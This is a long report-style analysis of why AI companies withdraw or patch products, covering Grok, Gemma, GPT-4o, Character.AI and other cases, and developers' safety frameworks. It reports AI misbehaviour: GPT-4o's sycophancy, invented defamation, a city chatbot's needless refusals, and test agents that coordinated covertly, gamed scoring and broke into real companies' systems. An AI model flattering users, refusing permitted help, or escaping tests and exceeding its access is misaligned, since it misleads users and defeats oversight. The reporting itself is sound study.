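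The suspension covered the account that posted on X. Trotta reports in *Antisemitic Posts on X by Grok Chatbot Raise Questions about Musk's xAI* that CNN questioned Grok in a chat on the same day, but without the time of the exchange, this doesn't prove that private chat kept running after the freeze. xAI certainly did not withdraw Grok as a product. On July 9, the day after the freeze, it released a new version, Grok 4, as it had scheduled before the incident.

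Three explanations followed within days. Grok's account blamed "an earlier model iteration", which nobody at xAI repeated. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). xAI apologized late on July 11 and blamed outdated instructions that the update had restored by mistake. They told Grok to match the tone of other posts, reply like a human, keep the conversation engaging and not fear offending "people who are politically correct". xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to amplify hate speech already in the thread.

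xAI's explanation is the best supported, because its engineers had tested which lines caused the behavior. It is also compatible with Musk's, since a bot that copies its users' tone is easy to manipulate. But some of the posts contained Nazi references that no user had asked for, which manipulation alone can't explain. And "outdated" is a generous description of instructions so similar to the ones xAI had added on purpose the weekend before. xAI removed the new line about political incorrectness on July 8. The revised prompt nevertheless allowed such claims again, provided they had "empirical evidence" behind them, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found. Within days Grok was back on X with much the same political brief and better protection against provocation.

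The May and July incidents are the most similar pair in the table. Both involved the same kind of fault in xAI's Grok, and in both the output repeated far-right ideas. xAI patched Grok in May while it kept running, but switched off its replies in July. One plausible reason is that praising Hitler and describing camps is worse than adding an irrelevant paragraph about farm murders. Another is that xAI could fix the May fault by restoring the previous prompt, whereas in July its engineers didn't know at first which instructions had caused the fault, and people were actively making the outputs worse.

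### Fifteen minutes in August

X suspended Grok's account on August 11, 2025. The suspension lasted roughly 15 minutes according to Herbert's *Elon Musk's Grok claims it was suspended from X for accusing Israel* (2025), or around 20 according to Analytics Insight's *Musk's Grok AI Briefly Suspended on X for Claiming Israel Commits Genocide*. Arab News reported in *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025) that visitors to the account saw X's standard notice about a rule violation.

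Many headlines attributed Grok's suspension to its statement that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza, but the source for this explanation was Grok itself. Gizmodo (2025) collected at least three contradictory answers from Grok, including one that attributed the suspension to inappropriate posts that xAI had since removed. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that Grok also listed technical bugs and incorrect answers that users had flagged among the causes. A chatbot has no information about why a platform suspended it unless someone provides it, but it will produce a plausible explanation if asked. Musk wrote that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason.

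Musk's version is no better documented, because neither X nor xAI gave an official account. An automatic filter may have reacted to the word "genocide", opponents may have reported the account in large numbers, or an employee may have suspended it and been overruled by a colleague. The quick reversal fits all three explanations. After the account returned, Grok gave a more cautious answer about Gaza, calling war crimes likely and genocidal intent unproven. One changed answer is weak evidence of a patch, since chatbots often answer the same question differently. The case doesn't establish whether criticism of Israel gets a model suspended.

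### A senator's complaint about Gemma

Gemma is a family of small open-weight models that Google publishes for developers. Until the end of October 2025, anyone could also try it in AI Studio, a Google website for building AI applications. At a Senate hearing on October 29, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee raised the case of Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who was suing Google, alleging that its models had called him a child rapist. A Google vice president replied that "hallucinations", false statements that a model invents, were a known problem.

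Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive the next day that Gemma had invented an accusation against her too. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma described non-consensual acts with a state trooper during a 1987 campaign and supplied links to news articles. There was no such trooper, the links led to error pages or unrelated stories, and her campaign was in 1998. She called the output defamation and told Google to "shut it down until you can control it."

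Google removed Gemma from AI Studio on the evening of October 31. According to the TechCrunch report reprinted in Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), Google's public post did not discuss Blackburn's complaint. Google wrote that it was removing the model because people who were not developers had been asking it factual questions in AI Studio, and Gemma was never intended for consumers. Developers kept access through Google's API.

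The removal fits Google's stated reason, since it keeps casual users away from a model that often gets facts wrong, but it does little about the complaint. In a second letter, on November 19, Blackburn (2025) objected that Gemma had been downloaded more than 200 million times and that other companies had already built it into hundreds of applications. Google could not have recalled those copies, but it could have stopped offering new ones or published a version less likely to invent crimes. Google's reason also doesn't explain why it removed the model one day after a senator's letter, when non-developers could have misused the site in this way for as long as Gemma had been on it.

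Blackburn also argued that the harm was avoidable, because Gemini, Google's main consumer model, invented nothing when she asked it the same question. This is partly fair, although a small model that developers run on their own machines can't have every protection of a large hosted one. She further argued that the outputs were part of a pattern of bias against conservatives, but two conservative victims don't establish a pattern. A model that invents crimes in response to a leading question may do the same to Democrats, and she offered no comparison in either letter.

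### Patches that left the product running

In the week of the image pause, a user in India posted a screenshot of Gemini's answer to whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini's answer was that some experts had described his policies as fascist, but its answers about Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were far more guarded. An Indian minister said publicly that the answer about Modi broke Indian law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and politics.

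The warning about reliability was much like the one Raghavan had given about the images, but this time users did not lose a feature. Google did not publish what it had changed, so outsiders could not tell whether the patch also removed accurate answers to a reasonable question.

In September 2024, a video showed Amazon's voice assistant Alexa listing reasons to vote for Kamala Harris after it had declined to give any for Donald Trump. Amazon called this an error and corrected it within hours. The company said staff had written preset refusals for questions about Trump and Joe Biden but had not yet added one for Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate that summer. If so, Alexa's answers were one-sided because a measure meant to treat the candidates alike was out of date. After the correction, Alexa refused both questions, which treated the candidates equally but gave voters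 less information.

Democrats also complained that summer, after Biden withdrew and Grok falsely told users that the party had missed the deadline to change its candidate on the ballot in nine states. Several states' chief election officials asked for a correction, and xAI changed Grok to direct people with election questions to the government site Vote.gov. The correction took weeks, even though the falsehood was easy to check and concerned people's ability to vote for a candidate.

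The next February, users found that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Czopek quotes xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin, who blamed a former OpenAI employee new to xAI's culture and wrote that the company reversed the change "as soon as it was pointed out". But in tests that April, The Decoder reports, Grok no longer named the two men as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have adjusted the model in another way, or the model's sources may have shifted. Either way, publishing the system prompt, as xAI began to do in May, lets outsiders check only one of the ways a company can steer political answers.

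### What the cases have in common

Almost all these failures reached the public in a form that was easy to share. Tay and Grok posted on social networks, where everyone could see their words. Gemini, Alexa and BabyQ answered one person at a time, and their answers became scandals only after screenshots or videos of them spread. This fits the finding by Johnson and colleagues that visible criticism speeds up the abandonment of algorithms.

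Many of the complaints also came from people with power over the company, including a US senator, an Indian minister, state election officials and, in Grok's case, the owner. Starbuck's experience suggests that this power matters. He had already sued Google over similar fabrications, but Gemma stayed in AI Studio until a senator wrote about her own case. This doesn't prove that her office made the difference, because the hearing had also brought both cases more attention. A powerful complainant isn't necessary, since ordinary users and journalists were enough to end Tay, and scientists were enough to end the Galactica demonstration.

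The eight pulls consistently disrupted little of the companies' business. Companies switched off an account, a demonstration, a stand-alone chatbot, one image function or one page on a website. No company withdrew a general-purpose model from businesses that had built products on it. Google kept Gemini's text answers and Gemma's programming interface available, and xAI released a new model during the scandal over its public account. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will hesitate more once other products depend on a model, and this pattern is consistent with that concern.

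Political direction alone doesn't explain why companies pulled some models and only patched others. Conservatives' complaints preceded the Gemini pause and the removal of Gemma from AI Studio, but they also preceded the Alexa incident, which led only to a patch. Far-right outputs from Grok led to a patch in May and a suspension of its replies in July. Companies also chose patches after critics of the right objected to Grok shielding Musk and Trump, and after the Indian government objected to Gemini linking Modi to fascism. Fourteen famous cases that differ in severity and reach can't rule out a political tilt, but they do show that companies don't pull models only when one side complains.

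Companies nearly always described the failure as technical or procedural: an error, an outdated instruction, an unauthorized change, or the wrong kind of user. These reasons sound neutral, and some are well supported, but they rarely explain why one failure led to a six-month pause and another to an overnight patch. The conditions for bringing a product back were even vaguer. Microsoft wanted to be confident that it could anticipate abuse before it brought Tay back, and Google promised extensive testing of Gemini's images, but neither company published a standard that outsiders could use to judge whether the product was ready.

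## Which other failures lead to withdrawal, and which are left running?

OpenAI took four days in April 2025 to reverse an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. New York City took 22 months to close its business chatbot after reporters showed that it gave unlawful advice. Neither these failures nor the others in the table below were mainly about politics or offensive speech. One plausible explanation for the difference in speed is that organizations quickly pull a product when its failure is sudden, visible and easy to trace, and leave slower or more private harms to patches and lawsuits. Several of the cases fit this explanation, but New York's and at least one other do not.

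| Case | Harm | Exposure | Time to action | Response | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery, support for rash decisions | ChatGPT, with 500 million weekly users | 2 days to a patch, 4 to a full reversal | Rollback | Too much weight on short-term feedback |
| Apple's news summaries, January 2025 | False headlines under publishers' names | Owners of the latest iPhones who chose the feature | About a month from the BBC's complaint | Feature suspension | Improvements under way |
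| New York's chatbot, 2024 to 2026 | Unlawful advice to businesses | About 35 questions a day in mid-2025 | 22 months from the first report | Patches, then withdrawal | Cost |
| Tessa, May 2023 | Diet tips for people with eating disorders | Unknown | 7 months from the first known complaint, a day from the last | Patches, then suspension | Possibly harmful information |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | Alleged encouragement of suicide and self-harm | Unknown number of minors | 13 months from the first suit over a death | Open-ended chat closed to under-18s | Regulators' questions, teen safety |
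| GPT-4o itself, February 2026 | Alleged part in suicides | 0.1% of users a day by the end | Eight suits pending at retirement | Withdrawal from ChatGPT only | Low use, newer models |
| Grok's images, January 2026 | Sexualized pictures of real people | Public replies on X | About two weeks | Partial restrictions | Holding abusers accountable |
| Test break-ins, July to September 2026 | Intrusions into outside companies | Several companies' systems | Not applicable | No public model known to have been pulled | Faults in test environments |

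### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which it had offered in ChatGPT for almost a year. The new version was sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. The longer of OpenAI's two accounts of what happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about a decision that went wrong.

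The fault began in training. OpenAI has a model write answers to prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

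The review before launch had several parts, and most of the results were good:

- **Offline evaluations**, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked fine.
- **An A/B test**, in which a small number of users received the new version, suggested that they liked it.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance.
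- **Expert testers**, who chat with each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", were less happy. Some thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because its test results were good, even though a few experienced people disliked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was particularly poor at detecting flattery, because users are likely to enjoy flattering answers. The training signal had the same weakness, so the test could not catch the flattery that the training encouraged.

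OpenAI reversed the update quickly. Staff monitored it for two days after the full release and concluded on Sunday, April 27 that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a similar sequence, with a mild correction on early evidence and a stronger one afterwards. It helped that OpenAI had a working earlier version and that nobody had to lose access to ChatGPT.

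OpenAI's description of the harm became more serious after the rollback. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said that such conversations could be unsettling or cause distress. The second, published on May 2, raised concerns about mental health and added that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had therefore rolled back the update before it had shown that anyone was injured, or even decided how serious the problem was.

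OpenAI also changed its launch rules. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults can now block a launch, even if A/B test results are good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or testers' impressions. The company added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. These rules apply before release and set no level of sycophancy at which OpenAI would pull a model already in use.

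### False headlines and unlawful advice

Apple took longer to suspend its AI summaries of iPhone notifications, although their errors were easier to check. In December 2024, a summary that appeared to come from the BBC falsely said that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster complained that month and heard nothing until January, when Apple promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. Press groups thought a label was inadequate. After another error, in a summary of *Washington Post* headlines, Apple disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps and kept them, in italics, for other apps.

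Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. A language model can't meet that standard, so in practice it would have meant a permanent ban. Apple set no public standard. It brought the summaries back in a test version in July 2025, with a warning that AppleInsider did not find on any other category of app, and released them to everyone in September. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, Apple has not been forthcoming about what it changed. Its writer used to see about one wrong summary a week and has noticed none since the summaries returned, though this is only one person's experience.

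New York City kept its chatbot online after reporters found mistakes that anyone could check against the city's own laws. The New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023) had presented it as the first citywide AI chatbot to help business owners deal with government. In March 2024 it told reporters that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal. A few days later, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), Mayor Eric Adams said that staff were identifying the problems and that the bot would stay online. One of his advisers compared it to MapQuest, a map service that had improved since its early days.

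The city patched the chatbot instead. It added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, but when a reporter asked the bot whether its answers were suitable for professional business advice, the bot said yes. Later the city appeared to limit the questions the bot would answer. In March 2025, a year after the first report, officials expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general.

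By then the typical failure had changed. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) gives few examples of unlawful advice and many of unhelpful refusals. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, the bot replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. The city claimed more than 95% accuracy, but the auditors found that this figure left out answers the city had rated as having room for improvement. When they counted every question asked, they calculated an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Of the 70 people who left feedback that July and August, 50 were dissatisfied. People with complaints may be more likely to leave feedback, so the share of all users who were dissatisfied was probably lower, but the city's method counted everyone who left no feedback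 as satisfied.

A member of the incoming mayor's transition team, who had read the earlier reporting on the chatbot, suggested it as a possible saving, so its shutdown had little to do with any new finding. The Markup reported that Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By February 4, 2026, the city had taken it offline and posted a notice that the beta test was over, although officials had told the auditors they had no plans to move it out of beta.

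The people harmed in the two cases were not equally able to complain. Apple put false headlines beside the names of news organizations, which noticed at once and could publish their complaints. In New York the likely victims were workers and tenants. A waiter whose employer kept some of the tips would have no way of knowing that the city's chatbot had told the employer this was allowed. But reporters tested the bot themselves and published what they found, so lack of publicity can't explain why it kept running for another 22 months. A better explanation is that Adams had promoted the chatbot as a model for other cities and would have had to admit failure if he withdrew it, whereas his successor could blame him for it.

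### Tessa before and after the screenshots

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers had designed it to choose from prewritten answers. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran it, added a feature that could generate new ones. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the organization and that it would not have agreed.

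Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes three complaints about Tessa. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organization, sent screenshots of the bot telling her to choose "healthy" snacks over chips. The wording was quickly removed. Early in 2023, NEDA notified Cass of another unsuitable answer, this one from the generative feature, and Cass fixed that too. In May, Tessa advised Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, to eat at most 2,000 calories a day and lose one or two pounds a week. She posted about it on social media. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she supplied her screenshots, and Fortune (2023) quotes NEDA's promise of "a complete investigation".

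Of these cases, this one comes closest to a test of publicity, because the product, the owner and the kind of harm stayed roughly the same. Two private complaints led to patches, and a public one led to suspension. The comparison is imperfect because calorie targets are more dangerous than advice about snacks, and a third incident is a good reason to doubt that the first two repairs had worked. An operator can't delete every bad sentence a generative model might produce, as it could with a scripted one.

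Timing also made Tessa harder to keep. NEDA was about to close its human helpline, which tens of thousands of people contacted each year, and had described the chatbot to volunteers as part of the transition. Maxwell's complaint arrived within days of national coverage of that decision. Ostroff pointed out that people who had relied on the helpline could soon have neither the helpline nor the chatbot. Pulling a product does less good when its owner has already removed the alternative, though NEDA still had a screening tool and other online resources.

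### Suicides, lawsuits and minors

Character.AI is a start-up whose users chat with AI personas, most of them created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with its chatbots. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors the day she sued. The company left the chatbots open to teenagers for another 13 months.

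On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25, with a limit of two hours a day in the meantime. It cited questions from regulators and said it wanted to set a precedent for teen safety. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) lists other pressures. Two Texas families had sued, alleging that a bot encouraged one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The US Federal Trade Commission was examining seven companies, including Character.AI. The start-up had also taken down individual personas after journalists reported them, including one modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barring minors was a bigger step for the business than removing a persona because it meant giving up a whole group of customers.

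The restriction addressed only part of the alleged problem. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called it a "good first step" but objected that design features that create emotional dependence remained in place for adults. She also warned that abruptly cutting off already dependent teenagers might hurt them. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

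Courts have decided little so far. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026) and several others (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). A settlement compensates a family without deciding whether the chatbot caused the death. In October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Forty attorneys general then intervened. One of their concerns is that the limits on minors are voluntary, so a buyer could remove them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

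OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for most of the 21 months after its launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but brought it back for paying customers who complained. It returned partly because some users missed its warm, agreeable style, although OpenAI had earlier had to correct the model for flattery.

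The final retirement came on February 13, 2026. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes it to concern about psychological harm and notes eight lawsuits alleging that the model's affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OpenAI (2026) instead said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that newer models had gained the qualities its admirers liked. The announcement did not mention the lawsuits. They may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI retired three other older models on the same day, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that businesses could keep using GPT-4o through the company's API, so OpenAI probably had not judged the model too dangerous for anyone to use.

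*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 more complaints against the company on two days in October 2026, eight of them from states. The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised its products as safe while they encouraged violence, suicide and delusions. This accusation covers years of product design and marketing, so OpenAI can't answer it by switching off one model or rolling it back.

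### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, often beneath the original picture. The victims were identifiable, the source of the images was obvious, and anyone could see how many requests succeeded.

X first responded on January 9, 2026, by allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok on the network, though free users could still do so in the separate Grok app. X argued that the limit would make abusers easier to hold accountable. This may deter some of them, but it left the function available to anyone willing to pay. On January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers, and that X would block the generation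 of such images in places where they were illegal.

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and restored access on February 1. Malaysia blocked it on January 11 and restored access on January 23. Both restored access after X had promised safeguards. The Philippines also blocked Grok in mid-January and restored access later that month. Grok kept running in most other countries. Six months earlier, xAI had switched off Grok's public replies on the day it praised Hitler, so the company could have acted faster on the images. Perhaps it saw the antisemitic posts as its own error and the images as misuse by customers. People also paid for image generation, so suspending it completely would have cost xAI more.

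### Agents that broke out of tests

The break-ins of 2026 were probably the most dramatic failures in the table, but no company involved is known to have withdrawn a public model over them. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluator METR (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

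Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that it had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It blamed both the misconfiguration and the models' behavior, which it judged misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

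OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". It paused some training for two weeks in August, then stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now runs frontier training without a live connection. These measures were costly, but they and the decision to shelve the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra applied to development, so ChatGPT's users lost nothing.

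There is a reasonable case for not withdrawing a chatbot over this. The agents escaped from test environments, so withdrawing it from the public would not have closed the gap they used. But the fault may not have been confined to the tests. A model that ignores signs that it is attacking a real company might also be reckless when a customer gives it a task, and the states suing OpenAI make a related argument. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that agents may act against their users' intentions, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tested the agents.

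### Visibility, cost and the time it takes to prove harm

Tessa's suspension is the best evidence that systems are pulled sooner when their failures are visible, and Apple's suspension is consistent with that. But the failures of Grok's image generation and New York's chatbot were just as visible and easy to trace, and their owners kept them running. GPT-4o's flattery was harder to see because the harm was gradual and spread across private conversations, yet OpenAI reversed it faster than Apple dealt with a false headline.

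What the operator stood to lose explains the rollback better than visibility does. Restoring the previous week's version of GPT-4o took only an update that OpenAI itself regretted away from ChatGPT's users. Apple gave up an optional feature in two categories of app, and Tessa was a free service that earned NEDA no money. By contrast, keeping teenagers off Character.AI meant losing customers, and removing GPT-4o altogether had already provoked a backlash from subscribers. New York is again harder to explain, because its bot received only about 2,200 questions in two months and would have been cheap to close, but closing it would have been politically damaging for the person who had the power to decide.

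Some responses may also be slow because the harm takes longer to establish. A reader can disprove a headline in a minute, but to show that a chatbot contributed to a suicide, investigators need the conversations, the person's medical history and some idea of what would have happened without the chatbot. The people who know most may be dead or bound by a settlement. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* concerns a mother who is suing over the death of her daughter, whose conversation nobody else could have seen as it happened. Later tests may not help either. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI describes chats from 2025 in which bots allegedly told users to starve themselves, but Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behavior after the company had added safeguards.

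This can justify some delay, especially where an abrupt withdrawal could itself hurt dependent users. It can't excuse the delay in New York, where the evidence was complete on the first day. It also doesn't fully explain the conduct of Character.AI, which changed its rules on sexual conversations the day it was sued, long before anything was proved in court. Temporary measures such as the two-hour limit need less proof than a ban, because a company can easily reverse them if the suspicion is wrong. But Character.AI didn't announce that limit until a year after Garcia's lawsuit, and then only as a step toward the ban.

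## What do developers' own rules say about suspending a model?

Large developers' published rules mostly cover whether to release a model, and much less often whether to pull one that people already use. OpenAI and Anthropic describe in detail the capabilities, in hacking or biology for example, that a model would need to have before they would add safeguards or delay a launch. Neither company's main safety framework sets a level of hateful, defamatory or politically slanted output at which it would switch off a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting among the features such policies share, but the commitment is to stop *developing* a model if dangerous capabilities appear before suitable protections are ready.

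### OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field before deploying it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

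OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers risks of severe harm, including any incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for hacking, weapons and loss of control over a model. In the first tier for biological and chemical weapons, a model gives little advantage over a search engine. In the second, it helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, more than the tools available in 2021 would. In the third, it helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself.

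The tests used to place a model in a tier are only proxies, so OpenAI makes what it calls a holistic judgment from all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. If the risk is still too high after safeguards, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented."

A model can reach the highest risk level and still be released. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first such commitment by a leading developer. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without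 a person guiding each step. OpenAI still judged its new safeguards good enough for release, but at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI has an incident response plan for models already in use. A report can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, contain the problem and look for the cause. The framework summarizes this process but doesn't give a severity scale or a threshold for taking a model offline. The internal plan may contain both, but customers and critics can't hold the company to a threshold they haven't seen.

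OpenAI describes one automatic response after release. A monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions and stops activity that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before Astra continues, while a task run through the API stops. OpenAI expects the monitor to interrupt some legitimate work. These false alarms are tolerable because each one interrupts only one user's task, whereas a false alarm that suspended the whole model would affect everyone who uses it.

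### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

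This is a serious argument about the race to build more capable models, but a weaker one about pulling a particular model over a particular fault. When xAI switched off Grok's replies in July 2025, the posts stopped and no rival gained a lasting technical lead. The argument would apply if customers moved to a competitor's model with the same fault, because the harm would continue there.

Anthropic's current policy has one firm commitment to delay that depends on competition. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other circumstances, Anthropic "would strongly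 consider pausing development and/or deployment." Version 3.1, an earlier revision, had already clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, even if no rule requires it.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models, explaining why it believes their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do in response. If the report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much the same risk anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. A bad report could lead Anthropic to withdraw a model, but no finding automatically requires it to.

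One numerical threshold in the policy is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that probably comes from automating research. Crossing it calls for tighter security, closer monitoring and, if Anthropic redacts important parts of the risk report, outside review. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its research on social effects and its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers.

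In November 2026, Anthropic chose to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause applies to new models, so it doesn't take anything away from existing customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and said he hoped to formalize them over time. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gave no test for reaching that conclusion.

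### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 have a similar emphasis, with one exception. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines "critical capability levels" and requires a review before the general release of a model that reaches one. One level covers harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behavior systematically in high-stakes settings. A one-sided answer about a politician would be far below that level. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta assesses whether a model would enable particular catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. It would not release a model at its "high" risk level and would stop developing one at its "critical" level.

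xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is the exception because it gives pass marks for behavior. To be acceptable for deployment, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. It must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a set of tests in which a prompt puts pressure on the model to state something that contradicts what it otherwise gives as true.

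The second limit is very loose, since a model could lie in 49% of the tests and pass. MASK is designed to pressure models to lie, so this doesn't mean that half of Grok's ordinary answers could be false, but it is hard to see why 49% would be acceptable and 50% not. Still, an outsider can run the test and compare the result with the limit, which isn't possible when a company promises only to use its judgment. A model could have praised Hitler and still met both limits, because neither measures hate speech or political slant.

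xAI also has the most explicit rule for a running system. If leaving the system on would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, xAI would shut it down temporarily until it had a more targeted response. The company's actual shutdown of Grok's public replies concerned antisemitic posts, which were well below that level of harm.

| Company | Main trigger | Numbers | Who decides | After release |
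|---|---|---|---|---|
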